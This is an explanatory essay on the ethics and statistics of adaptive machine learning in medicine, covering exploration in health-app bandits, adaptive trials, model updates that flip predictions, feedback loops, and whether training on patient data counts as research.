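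In *reBandit*, Ghosh, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe a similar algorithm of the same name, designed for MiWaves, a trial of an app to help people aged 18 to 25 use less cannabis. They planned for 120 participants. Twice a day for 30 days, the algorithm would decide whether to send each participant a supportive message, with the chance of sending one kept between 20% and 80%. The reward was a score from 0 to 3 for engagement with the app, so it has the same weakness as the app-use rewards discussed earlier. Before the trial, they compared reBandit with a fully pooled algorithm and with a coin toss in 15 simulated settings based on 42 people from an earlier study.

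| Simulated setting | reBandit | Fully pooled | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages have little effect, nobody tires of them | 128.5 | 127.8 | 127.8 |
| Messages have little effect, everyone tires of them quickly | 119.6 | 119.6 | 110.3 |
| Messages have a large effect, nobody tires of them | 132.3 | 132.2 | 131.1 |
| Messages have a large effect, everyone tires of them quickly | 121.2 | 121.2 | 115.4 |

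The figures are average total rewards per user, out of a possible 180. If people never tire of the messages, deciding by coin toss whether to send one reduces the reward by less than 1%. If they tire quickly, it reduces the reward by 5% to 8%, because messages keep going to people who have had enough. Rewards under reBandit and full pooling differed by less than one point in every setting. Ghosh and colleagues note that the way they added these effects made the simulated users more alike, which would reduce any advantage of personalisation.

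### The older dispute over shifting the odds

Doctors and statisticians argued about this kind of learning long before health apps. An ordinary clinical trial assigns patients to two treatments with fixed odds, usually even. In response-adaptive randomisation, the odds shift during the trial towards the treatment with the better results so far.

A famous early example is the trial that Robert Bartlett and colleagues reported in 1985 in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*. It tested ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, in newborn babies whose lungs were failing. The first baby got ECMO and survived. The second got conventional treatment and died. The odds of being assigned to ECMO had by then risen, and the next ten babies all got it and survived. Eleven of the 12 babies received what turned out to be the better treatment, but many specialists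 would not accept a result with only one baby in the comparison group. Later trials therefore had to assign babies to conventional treatment again. In a British trial with even odds, published in 1996, 30 of 93 babies assigned to ECMO died, compared with 54 of 92 assigned to conventional care.

Spencer Hey and Jonathan Kimmelman criticised shifting odds in *Are outcome-adaptive allocation trials ethical?* (2015), mainly for trials of two treatments. One problem is efficiency. If a share q of patients gets treatment A, the number of patients needed for a given precision is roughly proportional to

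1 / (q × (1 − q))

To compare two treatments with the same precision, a trial that splits patients 80:20 needs about 56% more of them than one that splits them evenly. Suppose treatment A succeeds in 60% of patients and treatment B in 50%. An even trial of 200 patients would have about 90 failures. An equally precise trial that gave A to 80% of patients would need about 313 patients and have about 131 failures.

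Changes over time can also distort the result. Suppose the two treatments are equally good, but the success rate rises from 40% among the first 100 patients to 60% among the next 100, because the later patients are less ill. If the first 100 are split evenly between the treatments and the split then shifts by chance to 80:20 in favour of A, A will have 68 successes in 130 patients (52%) and B will have 32 in 70 (46%). A looks better only because a larger share of its patients came from the healthier group.

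Defenders can answer both points. Statisticians can correct for changes over time by comparing patients who joined in the same period. The count of failures is also less damning than it looks, because the extra 113 patients would have been ill anyway. If the even trial stopped at 200 and the next 113 patients all got A, there would be about 135 failures among the 313, slightly more than in the 80:20 trial. Donald Berry, a statistician who has designed many adaptive trials, is a prominent defender of the approach, especially for trials that compare several treatments at once. Researchers in these trials can keep a fixed share of patients on the standard treatment and quickly move the rest away from failing drugs.

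For two treatments, a good deal depends on how many patients are waiting outside the trial. The 80:20 trial saves about four failures among the 313 patients. But if it recruits 100 people a year, its result arrives more than a year later than the even trial's. If 500 patients a year are getting B elsewhere in the meantime, the delay causes about 56 more failures. The critics have the better argument for a common disease. For a rare one, most patients may be in the trial, so few people lose by the delay and the interests of those inside count for more. (The example is generous to shifting odds, since it assumes an 80:20 split in the right direction from the first patient.)

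Health apps avoid part of this conflict. An app records the outcome of each decision within hours, then makes many more decisions about the same user, who can benefit from what it has learned. A drug trial may take months to measure each outcome and often treats each patient only once.

### From prompts to drug doses

The arithmetic for the two toothbrushing prompts applies to drug doses as well, but what is lost is different. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a child's usual bedtime insulin dose carries a 1% risk of a severe low each night and an alternative carries 2%. A system that must keep using the alternative on 20% of nights causes

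0.2 × (0.02 − 0.01) × 90 = 0.18

extra severe lows per child over 90 nights. Among 1,000 children, that is 180 severe lows, any of which could cause a seizure. No number of better-brushed teeth makes up for that, so it would be a mistake to carry over a probability limit from a prompting app to a dosing system because it worked well there. Insulin from one decision may also still be acting at the next, which makes it harder to tell which dose caused a low.

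The first safeguard is to limit the actions the system may try. HeartSteps never sends a suggestion when the phone's sensors indicate that the user may be driving, whatever the model predicts. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) write in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* that when an action such as giving a drug can have side effects, the patient's current state should restrict the choices. A dosing system could rule out any increase while glucose is low or falling, and otherwise explore only among doses that the child's doctor considers equally good. On the doctor's present evidence, exploring among those doses does not make the child's care worse. Once one dose looks clearly better, this justification no longer holds.

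A second safeguard is a fallback policy, which takes over when the software fails. Each morning Oralytics sent every phone a schedule for the full 70 days, so that participants who lost contact with the server still got prompts. The schedule used the participant's latest data at first and a rougher version of it for the rest of the first two weeks. After that, it sent each prompt with 50% probability. If the server could not produce a schedule, every prompt was sent with that same probability. Random prompting is a sensible fallback for toothbrushing reminders, where the main aim is to keep some prompts coming, but random dosing would be reckless for insulin. The fallback there would have to be the patient's established dose or a handover to a person.

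Someone also has to notice when the system fails. In Oralytics, staff checked every day whether anyone had received too many or too few prompts, and the software sent automatic emails about faults, which had three grades of severity. By spring 2024, the algorithm had caused no faults of the most serious kind. In one lesser fault, the software exceeded a limit on data requests as more people joined, and could not read a participant's recent app use. In another, some participants got blank schedules because the central program did not wait long enough for the algorithm's answer. Clinical staff spotted this on a dashboard, and engineers fixed it the next working day. Trella and colleagues gave this fault the lowest grade, for problems that mainly affect later analysis, although those participants also missed their prompts. A dosing system would need to grade faults by their effect on the patient.

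Stopping rules are a third safeguard. An independent committee looks at a trial's results at set times and can end it when one treatment is clearly better or is doing harm. The British ECMO trial stopped early on its committee's advice. Each check has to demand stronger evidence than a single test at the end would, because repeated checks make a false positive more likely. If two treatments are equally good and a committee checks ten times at the usual 5% threshold, it has about a 19% chance of wrongly declaring a difference at some point.

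A rule for the whole trial does not help a person who is doing badly while the average looks good. That person needs an individual rule, such as a lower minimum once their own data suggest that the prompts are not helping. After their pilot, Liao and colleagues proposed a similar approach, in which the algorithm sends fewer suggestions whenever it lacks evidence that they work. In the toothbrushing example, cutting the minimum from 20% to 5% for one user would save about two of the 2.8 lost successes. Researchers would learn less about that user but could still estimate the average effect from everyone else.

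## Can an update that improves the average make care worse for some patients?

A system can also make care worse for someone without running any experiment, when its maker replaces the model with one that is better on average. Suppose an old model classifies 8,500 of 10,000 patients correctly and its replacement gets 8,700 right. The net gain is 200 patients, but that figure doesn't show how many predictions changed. The new model may be right about 600 patients whom the old one got wrong, and wrong about 400 whom the old one got right:

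8,500 + 600 − 400 = 8,700

This update causes 1,000 prediction flips, which are changes in the model's output for the same patient data. For a yes-or-no prediction, every flip either corrects an error or creates one. The same two accuracy figures could result from as few as 200 flips, all of them corrections, or as many as 2,800, if the new model fixed all 1,500 of the old errors and made 1,300 new ones.

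Accuracy also gives every error the same weight. Suppose 550 of the 600 corrections remove false alarms and 50 catch an emergency that the old model missed, while 250 of the 400 new errors are missed emergencies. The new model then misses 200 more emergencies than the old one, even though it makes fewer errors overall.

If nobody can tell in advance who the 400 patients will be, each patient's chance of an error falls from 15% to 13%, so everyone has a reason to prefer the new model. But the new errors may fall mostly on an identifiable group. Suppose 1,000 of the patients have kidney disease, and accuracy for them falls from 85% to 80% while accuracy for the other 9,000 rises from 85% to 87.8%. The new model is still right for 8,700 patients overall. A doctor treating someone with kidney disease would do better to keep the old version, but a developer who looked only at overall accuracy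 would not know that.

### Retraining a glucose model in four ways

Bilionis and colleagues used their glucose records to measure the effects of model updates. The records came from four American datasets of 99 to 181 young people each and covered about 11,300 patient-weeks in total. They sorted the patients into six batches by the date of their first record, then simulated a series of updates to a model that predicted high-risk weeks. The model used logistic regression, a simple statistical method that was the most stable of the four they tried. They tested each version on the next batch of patients and, separately, on a fixed 10% of patients kept out of training.

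The table compares their four retraining strategies. The detection gap is the difference between two groups, in percentage points, in the share of high-risk weeks the model detects. The last column shows how often versions of the model disagree when fitted to different random samples of the same data.

| Training data for each update | Average AUC | Detection gap, girls and boys | Detection gap, by caregiver's education | Disagreement |
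|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the first model stays in use) | 0.61 | 21 | 25 | 0.11 |
| Latest batch only | 0.61 | 13 | 20 | 0.11 |
| Random sample of all earlier batches | 0.64 | 17 | 15 | 0.10 |
| All earlier batches | 0.65 | 16 | 17 | 0.07 |

(The AUC and disagreement figures come from the analysis by sex, and those from the other analyses are similar.)

Leaving the model unchanged was risky. Its AUC was 0.04 lower than with full retraining, and its detection gaps were wider in all four of Bilionis and colleagues' comparisons, including those by age and household income.

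Retraining on the latest batch gave no better AUC than not retraining. The random sample gave a higher AUC, even though it was about the same size as an average batch, because it covered more children and a longer period. Bilionis and colleagues write that using only the latest batch consistently widened the gaps between groups. Their figures support this for age, education and income compared with full retraining, but the gap between girls and boys was smallest when only the latest batch was used.

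Each update flipped 0% to 7% of predictions. Bilionis and colleagues called a child's predictions unstable if more than 20% of them flipped over the series of updates. Predictions were unstable for 5.4% of children from lower-income households and 3.6% of those from higher-income ones, 5.2% of girls and 4.2% of boys, and 4.2% of older children and 1.3% of younger ones.

These differences are small. If the 496 participants were split evenly by sex, the gap between girls and boys would be two or three children. The study also counts flips without separating corrections from new errors, so it can't show how many children an update made worse off. An AUC of 0.65 is modest, and because the study used only past records, it has no health outcomes.

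A second measure of instability was how often refitted models agreed about the same child's week. Bilionis and colleagues set the limit at 75% agreement between pairs of models, which corresponds to about 85% of the models giving one answer and 15% giving the other. They report that 31.9% of children fell below this limit at some point, but their breakdown by group gives figures between 9% and 17%. They don't explain the mismatch, so neither the overall figure nor the group figures are a reliable estimate of how common the problem is.

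Their clearest evidence of arbitrary predictions comes from comparing models that were almost equally accurate. Two such models typically disagreed on 20% to 32% of predictions. A developer choosing between them on AUC alone would have no reason to prefer either, yet the choice would decide whether many families got a warning. Some flips therefore result from switching to a different, equally defensible model rather than from new knowledge about the child.

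### Forgetting earlier patients

Training only on recent data can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses accuracy on earlier kinds of patients as it adapts to new ones. A neural network uses the same parameters to make predictions for all its patients. If an update minimises error on new records alone, it can change these parameters in ways that make predictions for earlier patients worse, because the objective doesn't include errors on their records. For example, the X-ray model from Bethesda became less accurate there after retraining on images from Boston.

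The glucose sensor software added 1 mg/dL to everyone's readings, although most children needed no correction. If the next update uses only records from a new sensor that always reads 10 mg/dL too low, the best correction for those records is 10 mg/dL. Applying it to everyone raises the squared error for the children who needed no correction from 1 to 100.

One way to reduce forgetting is to keep old records in the training set. With equal numbers of old and new records, the best correction is 5.5. The squared error for the original majority is then about 30 instead of 100, but the error for children with the new sensor is about 20 instead of zero. The correction remains a compromise between the groups unless the model also receives the sensor type as an input.

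A developer who can't keep old records, perhaps for privacy reasons, can limit how far an update moves the model's parameters. Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, does this with a penalty like the one that kept the adapted seizure detectors close to the pooled model. However, it penalizes changes most heavily for the parameters that mattered most to the old predictions. A larger penalty protects earlier patients but makes the model slower to adapt.

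Discarding older training data sometimes helps patients. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work by Bret Nestor and colleagues on intensive care records from a Boston hospital. After the hospital changed its records software in 2008, retraining on only the past year's data worked best because it adapted fastest to the new format.

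### When extra data make a group worse off

Updates often keep the old training records and add records from new hospitals. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) studied this with data from 12 American hospitals, using 1,500 intensive care stays from each for training and 400 for testing. Their models used the first 24 hours of data from each stay to predict deaths. Adding records from one other hospital sometimes improved predictions and sometimes worsened them, and the same hospital's data raised AUC by 0.08 at one site but lowered it by 0.01 at another.

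Shen and colleagues then added data from the three hospitals most similar to the one being tested. At one hospital, accuracy for the worst-served demographic group rose from 58% to 83%. At another, overall AUC rose from 0.842 to 0.855, but accuracy for the worst-served group fell from 75% to 50%. They suspect that small samples explain the fall. In a group of four patients, a single changed prediction would cause a drop of that size. The result is weak evidence that the added data harmed that group, but it shows that a developer could easily miss such a harm or see one that isn't there.

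*When More is Less* (2023) similarly reports that adding a second hospital's data lowered accuracy for the worst-served group in 43% of cases. The added data came from the hospital where the researchers tested the model, so it should have been the most helpful source.

The suggested cause is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the outcome in the training data for reasons unrelated to the illness. Suppose 30% of patients at one hospital have pneumonia, and 5% at another. A model trained on X-rays from both can lower its average error by recognising the hospital, perhaps by a mark on the image. It will then tend to overestimate the risk for healthy patients at the first hospital and underestimate it for patients with pneumonia at the second.

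Choosing hospitals with demographically similar patients may not prevent this. Shen and colleagues found that differences in age, sex and race between two hospitals did not significantly predict how much accuracy a model lost when it moved from one to the other. How easily a simple classifier could distinguish the two hospitals' records was a better predictor, but its correlation with the loss was still weak (−0.30).

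### When a warning changes the record

Once doctors act on a model's predictions, the new data no longer describe what would have happened without the system.

In a hypothetical set of 100 weeks in which children's readings look alike, 60 would lead to a high-risk week if nobody acted. The model estimates the risk at 60%, which is above its 40% threshold, so it sends 100 warnings. The care team responds to all of them and prevents half of the high-risk weeks, so the new records show 30 high-risk weeks out of 100. A model retrained on those records estimates the risk at 30% and sends no warnings. The next 100 such weeks again lead to 60 high-risk weeks, 30 of which the care team could have prevented.

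Keeping the old records only delays the failure. If each update adds another batch of the same size, the estimated risk falls from 60% to 45%, then 40%, then 37.5%, and at that point the warnings stop.

A feedback loop occurs when a model's output changes the data that later versions learn from. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated one using real intensive care records divided into ten periods. They trained a model on one period to predict deaths, then applied it to the next as if staff were using it. When the model correctly predicted a death, they changed the record to a survival with a fixed probability, to represent staff preventing the death. They then retrained the model and repeated the process.

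When staff prevented 5% of correctly predicted deaths, one round of retraining left the model with an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.82 if they had prevented none. At the threshold the developers meant to catch 90% of deaths, the model correctly left 27% of survivors unflagged (its specificity) instead of 44%. That means 730 false alarms per 1,000 survivors instead of 560.

Prevented deaths may not explain all of this. Averaged over all rounds, specificity was 60% with no interventions, 48% when staff prevented 5% of predicted deaths, and 41% when they prevented 50%. If prevented deaths were the main cause, the tenfold increase should have lowered specificity by more. The simulation also assumed that staff neglected 1% of the patients whom the model correctly classified as safe, and it recorded those patients as deaths, which may account for part of the decline.

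One model's success can also degrade another model's training data. Vaid and colleagues simulated a system that warned of kidney injury, then trained a new model on the resulting records to predict deaths. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 followed a kidney injury. When the first system prevented half of the injuries it correctly predicted, 185 of those deaths no longer appeared in the records, and the new model's specificity was 54% instead of 63%.

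Scotland has faced this problem with SPARRA, a score already in use that estimates a person's risk of emergency hospital admission. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes the fourth version. General practitioners could already see scores from the third version and may have acted on them, so the data used to develop the fourth may partly reflect the success of the third.

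### When a wrong prediction comes true

A feedback loop can also make a model's mistakes look correct. Adam and colleagues consider a seriously ill patient who would survive with treatment. A model wrongly predicts death, the doctor trusts it and offers only comfort care, and the patient dies. The recorded outcome then matches the prediction, and the next version of the model learns to predict death for similar patients.

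One simulation of repeated model updates used about 31,000 intensive care stays, roughly 10% of which ended in death. At the start, the model wrongly predicted death for 20% of survivors. That rate rose with successive updates, while AUC stayed stable. The model still ranked patients in much the same order but put more of them above the threshold for predicting death, so a developer who monitored only AUC would have missed the problem.

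A model retrained every year did much better than one that was never updated when there was no feedback loop, but worse when there was one. Retraining on all the data slowed the growth in false predictions of death. Updates that used only the latest data did worst, including the past-year strategy that had worked best after the change of software.

Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis, and the numbers bear them out. If 10% of patients die and doctors follow every wrong prediction for the rest, the first update's data would have a death rate of

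0.10 + (0.90 × 0.20) = 28%

Any hospital would notice deaths nearly tripling. If doctors followed half of the wrong predictions, the death rate would be 19%, which is still easy to notice. A more realistic danger is a small rise in deaths among one kind of patient, for whom doctors already tend to think treatment is futile.

The best remedy in the simulation was to discard every new record in which the model had predicted death. But this also removes most of the new information about the sickest patients, for whom accurate predictions matter most.

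A prediction model can cause harm and still look accurate, even without retraining. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) imagine a hospital that offers radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, the hospital starts using a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only those predicted to live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

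In a hypothetical example, 100 patients have fast-growing tumours and 100 have slow-growing ones, and radiotherapy does not affect survival in the slow-growing group.

| | Fast-growing: alive at six months | Slow-growing: alive at six months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets radiotherapy | 40 | 60 | 0.60 |
| Only slow-growing tumours get it | 20 | 60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model's AUC rises, because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart.

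Conversely, a model's AUC falls when it successfully prompts doctors to help high-risk patients, because those patients' outcomes become more like everyone else's. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for a simple case with one treatment and two kinds of patient, that a change in AUC can't be interpreted without knowing who received the treatment before. They also show that a model whose risk estimates match the observed outcomes both before and after its introduction has changed no outcomes, so it was useless for deciding on treatment. In the glucose example, the model predicted a rate of 60%, but the observed rate was 30% because the model prevented half the high-risk weeks. A developer who retrains whenever predictions and outcomes diverge would retrain that model and remove its benefit.

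### Recording what the system did

The obvious remedy is to record each warning and what staff did about it. Akhil Vaid recommends that health systems promptly start tracking the patients whom predictions affect, according to Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*

These records help, but they don't restore the missing outcomes. Vaid and colleagues tried giving the retrained model an input showing whether staff had acted on a prediction, and also tried leaving out the patients whose predictions staff had acted on. Neither fully restored specificity in the retraining simulation. If a care team responds to every warning in the glucose example, it has no current records of similar children who received no help. The developer would have to rely on records from before the system's introduction, make assumptions about how well the help worked, or withhold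 a few warnings at random. Withholding warnings is a form of exploration, and some families would lose a warning that their child needed.

### Changing fewer correct predictions

A developer can also ask an update to preserve what the old model got right. Gagan Bansal and colleagues proposed a measure of this in 2019:

compatibility = (patients whom both models classify correctly) / (patients whom the old model classified correctly)

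In the opening example, compatibility is 8,100 / 8,500, or 95.3%. With the same accuracy figures, it could be anywhere from 84.7% to 100%.

This measure depends on a threshold, but doctors often use risk scores without one, for example to decide who gets the next free bed. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles, Denton and Wiens, 2023) therefore compares pairs of patients, one who had the outcome and one who didn't. A model ranks a pair correctly if it gives the patient who had the outcome the higher risk. Rank-based compatibility is the share of pairs ranked correctly by the old model that the new one also ranks correctly. In the paper's worked example, the old model ranks 26 of 30 pairs correctly and the new one ranks 28 correctly. The new model corrects three of the old model's errors but misranks one pair that the old model ranked correctly,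 so its compatibility is 25/26, or about 96%.

To make updates more compatible, they changed the learning objective to

α × (usual prediction error) + (1 − α) × (loss of compatibility)

With α = 1 this is ordinary training, and smaller values give more weight to preserving correct rankings. Ötles and colleagues tested the method on records from 8,577 intensive care patients, using 1,000 to build the old model, 5,000 for the update and the rest for evaluation. To make the comparison fair, they also produced 150 candidate updates with ordinary training and picked the one with the best combination of AUC and compatibility.

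In one typical setting, the new objective raised compatibility from 0.947 to 0.966, so the update reversed 3.4% of previously correct rankings instead of 5.3%, a reduction of about a third. AUC fell by 0.009. The drop was not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 0.030 to a gain of 0.011, so the experiment doesn't rule out a real loss. Of the 121 settings tested, 57 improved compatibility without a significant loss of AUC. In many of the others, compatibility improved but the model became less accurate.

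The old and new data in this test were random samples of the same records. Compatibility would probably be harder to maintain if patients or treatments had changed between versions. Ötles and colleagues also leave open whether doctors would notice or value the improvement.

For individual patients, compatibility has two other weaknesses. It is an average, so an update can score 95.3% even if all 400 of the new errors fall on patients with kidney disease. It also counts only patients whom the old model got right. The score therefore doesn't rise when an update corrects the prediction for someone the old model always got wrong, and a strong preference for compatibility could delay that correction. A developer should therefore measure new errors and corrections separately for each patient group.

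### Withholding uncertain predictions

Another option is abstention, in which the system gives no prediction when it has little basis for one. Bilionis and colleagues measured how much each child's week differed from the most similar weeks in the training data. If the average difference exceeded a limit, the system would refer the case to a clinician. They set the limit so that the system would withhold at most about 5% of predictions.

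Abstention generally improved accuracy for the remaining predictions, but its effect on gaps between groups varied. In one dataset, it slightly raised AUC and narrowed the gaps between income groups. In another, it barely changed AUC and widened the detection gap between older and younger children.

The children who lost predictions were not a random selection. The system withheld more than 10% of weekly predictions for 8.4% of children from lower-income households, compared with 5.3% of those from higher-income ones. The figures were 8.0% and 5.5% for children whose caregivers had less and more education, and 7.9% and 4.8% for younger and older children. (Bilionis and colleagues write that boys lost more predictions than girls, but their own figures have it the other way round, at 5.9% and 6.8%.)

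Whether abstention helps these children depends on what replaces the prediction. A clinician who promptly reviews the readings may do better than an unreliable model. At home, a family may get no warning and could easily assume that the child is fine, so the app would need to show that it has made no prediction.

Distance from the training data also identifies only some uncertain cases. In one of the datasets, many of the children whose predictions the system withheld had unusually unstable predictions. But a child with ordinary readings and a risk close to the threshold can also get a different answer after each update, and this method would not identify her.

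### Testing an update in the background

Before releasing a new version, a developer can run it alongside the old one on the same current patients' data, while clinicians and patients see only the old version's output. Once the outcomes are known, the developer can count how many of the old version's errors the new one corrected, and how many new errors it made, in each patient group.

A standard test for whether the difference could be due to chance calculates

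(corrections − new errors)² / (corrections + new errors)

A result above 3.84 meets the usual 5% threshold. For the 10,000 patients in the opening example, the result is 200² / 1,000 = 40, which is overwhelming evidence of an improvement. A group of 500 patients with the same rates would have 30 corrections and 20 new errors, for a result of 2. If the update had harmed that group, with 20 corrections and 30 new errors, the result would also be 2. The developer would need about 2,000 patients from the group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, and finding that many could take years if the illness is rare.

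Waiting also keeps patients on the less accurate version. In the example, each round of predictions for 10,000 patients contains 200 more errors than the new model would make. However, a short delay may sacrifice little accuracy if updates are already frequent. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* covers six years of emergency department records. A model that was never retrained had an average AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.893 for retraining every half year and 0.892 for retraining every quarter. On this evidence, the hospital could have retrained every half year instead of every quarter, halving the number of updates and the occasions for flips, without losing accuracy.

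Silent testing can also favour the wrong version, because the outcomes reflect how people responded to the old one. In the glucose example, the old version sends 100 warnings and the care team prevents half of the 60 high-risk weeks, leaving 30. A new version that would have sent the same warnings therefore appears to give 70 false alarms. A version that would have sent none appears to be right 70 times out of 100, although 60 of the 100 weeks would be high-risk if it replaced the old version.

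To avoid this bias, a developer could release the new version to a random half of the patients and compare their health with that of the other half. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* points out that an ordinary randomised trial typically takes a year or more, by which time the model it tested may be out of date. A random release at each update would be faster, and could measure missed emergencies and hospital admissions as well as accuracy, but it would detect only fairly large effects on health.

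## Is a patient whose data trains the system a research subject?

Releasing a new version to a random half of the patients to compare their health would be a clinical trial, and those patients would be research subjects. It is much less clear whether the routine learning that produces a new version counts as research. Medicine has separate rules for research. A researcher usually needs approval from an ethics board (in the United States, an institutional review board or IRB) and informed consent from each participant. A doctor who changes a child's insulin dose needs the family's agreement, but no board reviews the decision.

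### Practice and research

The usual starting point is the Belmont Report, which a US national commission published in 1979. Congress had set up the commission after newspapers revealed that government researchers had left Black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis for decades. The report defines practice as interventions that aim solely to improve an individual patient's wellbeing and have a reasonable expectation of success. It defines research as an activity that tests a hypothesis and draws conclusions in order to contribute to generalisable knowledge. US federal regulations, quoted in Bickel and Davis's *Research or Quality Improvement?*, similarly define research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge".

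These definitions classify an activity by its purpose, not by how new or dangerous it is, so giving a risky drug may count as practice and asking harmless questions may count as research. The purpose matters morally because researchers sometimes have reason to do things that a doctor who was only treating a patient would not. For example, a doctor who runs a trial must turn away a patient who fails the entry criteria, even if the trial drug would probably help that patient. The Belmont Report recommends ethics review for any activity that contains an element of research, even if the activity also treats the patient.

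A glucose monitor's warning to a child's parents about the week ahead is part of clinical practice. It is harder to say whether sending a copy of the child's record to the developer to refit the model is practice or research.

### The case for calling it research

Sparrow and Hatherley, with Justin Oakley and Chris Bain, addressed this in *Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine Be Classified as Research?* (2024). They argue for a strong presumption that it is research:

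1. Training a medical model on patients' data before its release is research.
2. Learning after release is essentially the same process with newer data.
3. A patient would usually get the same benefit from a system that did not learn from their data.
4. The learning therefore aims at general knowledge that helps other people. This makes it research, and makes the patients who supply the data research subjects.

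One objection is that nobody can state the hypothesis a neural network tests when it adjusts two million parameters. Sparrow and colleagues reply that people demand explanations of AI systems because they assume the systems contain knowledge about the world in a form that is hard for humans to read. This reply is reasonable, because a model that can predict dangerous highs in children outside its training data has captured something general, whether or not anyone can put it into words.

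They also argue that research subjects need protection for reasons other than risk. A doctor should put the patient's interests first, whereas a developer wants a better model and enlists the patient in building it, which changes the relationship even if no harm results.

The *American Journal of Bioethics* published the article with a set of commentaries, at least two of which in their titles reject the classification. Aquino and Carter (2024), in *Adaptive Medical Machine Learning Models Should Not Be Classified as Perpetual Research*, call for new regulatory solutions instead. ELSIhub, a catalogue of bioethics publications, lists another with the subtitle "Not human subjects research, not research at all". Binkley, Meda and de Lara (2024), in *Discerning the Nature of MAMLS* (medical adaptive machine learning systems), ask whether the systems are research, quality improvement or both.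 Andreas Kuersten's commentary is about evaluating such systems prudently.

### Does the status of the first training carry over?

Sparrow and colleagues base their claim about initial training on work by Melissa McCradden and colleagues. *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* outlines the pathway McCradden's group proposed, from exploring existing data to silent evaluation and then to evaluation in actual care.

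Even if initial training is research, the patients in the data may not legally be research subjects. The main US regulations, the Common Rule, cover federally funded research on people and exclude studies that use only de-identified data. CenterWatch's *Key Ways AI is Impacting IRB Review* notes that many AI projects may be exempt from IRB review for this reason or because they reuse existing data. The FDA's rules are stricter because, according to NIH guidance, they do not distinguish between identifiable and de-identified data. A project that trains a model to find people likely to develop a disease can therefore need IRB review even if its data are de-identified.

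This weakens the argument from initial training to later learning. If learning after release has the same status as initial training, it qualifies for the same exemptions, so a developer could accept that both are research and still owe the patients very little.

To justify stronger protection, Sparrow and colleagues need to show that learning during care adds risks or burdens, and they suggest several. The model may pick up false associations and become less safe. Doctors may not know that it has changed, and may trust it too much or too little. Collecting outcomes for the training data may require extra tests, clinic visits or expense, and storing them creates a privacy risk. Sparrow and colleagues admit that the worry about extra tests is somewhat speculative, but note that researchers often ask for them.

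These are better reasons for oversight than the similarity between the two kinds of training. The initial model usually learns from old records, so its training can't affect the care those records describe, but later learning can affect patients who are still using the system.

### Who gains from one patient's data?

The claim that patients would get the same benefit without contributing is true for any one patient, provided the others contribute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an update trained on new records from 10,000 children would prevent 500 missed lows a year among them. Without one child's records, the update would be almost exactly as good, so that child's family gains practically nothing by contributing. But if every family withheld its records, there would be no update, and each child would have an average of 0.05 more missed lows a year.

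Each family therefore benefits from other families' contributions to the shared learning, but not from its own. The learning still doesn't meet the Belmont definition of practice, which requires it to be solely for the child's wellbeing. But it is partly for her benefit, as long as she keeps using the monitor and receives the updates.

The claim is more accurate for brief encounters. Someone who has a single chest X-ray gets the result before the model learns from the image, and may never need the system again. The earliest participants in the toothbrushing trial were in a similar position.

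### A trainee instead of a machine

Doctors also learn from each patient and use what they learn on the next one, but nobody treats their patients as research subjects. *How Should We Regulate Adaptive Machine Learning Systems In Medicine* (Mitchell, 2024) describes a related comparison from a commentary by Anthony Weiss, chief medical officer of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Weiss proposes treating an adaptive system as a learning healthcare provider instead of a machine, with supervision like that of trainee doctors. He argues that machines and people are both fallible and biased, and that both keep adapting. Approving a device once makes little sense if the device later becomes something different.

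The comparison shows that learning from patients does not by itself turn care into research. It also suggests a sensible safeguard, which is to give a system more independence only as it proves reliable. A supervising doctor could check every warning from a new version at first, then only a sample.

A trainee, though, treats a limited number of patients under a supervisor who can ask for the reasoning behind a decision, while one update to an adaptive system can change the advice to thousands of patients overnight. A trainee also owes a duty to the patient in the room, and learns as a by-product of caring for that patient. A company that collects records to improve its product has no such duty, so the supervising doctor would have to represent the patient's interests against the company's as well as check the system's work.

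### Devices that learn for one patient

Sparrow and colleagues exempt devices that learn only from one patient and only for that patient's benefit, such as an implant that gets better at predicting its wearer's seizures. They regard such learning as clinical practice, or perhaps quality improvement. The exemption does not apply if the results also improve other people's devices, so it does not cover federated learning, even though the raw data stay with the patient.

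A glucose app might both fine-tune a pooled model on a child's own readings and send the resulting changes back to a server. Only the fine-tuning qualifies for the exemption. In the selective method that Campana and colleagues tested, a wearable device also uses its wearer's data to calculate gradients for strangers' devices, and that use would not qualify either.

HeartSteps learned separately for each participant, but it kept exploring partly for the researchers' benefit. A device that tries a second-best action only to find out what suits its wearer may qualify as practice rather than research, but not if it keeps doing so to provide data for a later analysis.

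### The maker's interest in more patients

The maker of a monitor profits from selling it to a family that doesn't need it, whether the monitor is locked or adaptive. If it is adaptive, the maker also gets the child's records, which make the product better and easier to sell to others. Sparrow and colleagues call this a moral hazard, meaning that one party has an incentive to disregard risks to another.

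The temptation to enroll patients for their data may be greatest with unusual patients, whose data are especially useful for training. A child with a rare form of diabetes might get a free monitor because her records are valuable, even though the model works badly for her. A maker could also have the opposite incentive and exclude patients who would benefit from the system but whose data would make it harder to train.

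Sparrow and colleagues identify a plausible incentive but give no evidence of how often makers act on it. A doctor who prescribes the monitor normally has no stake in the model, which gives the family some protection. The family has less protection if a hospital builds its own model, because the hospital then both recommends it and wants the data.
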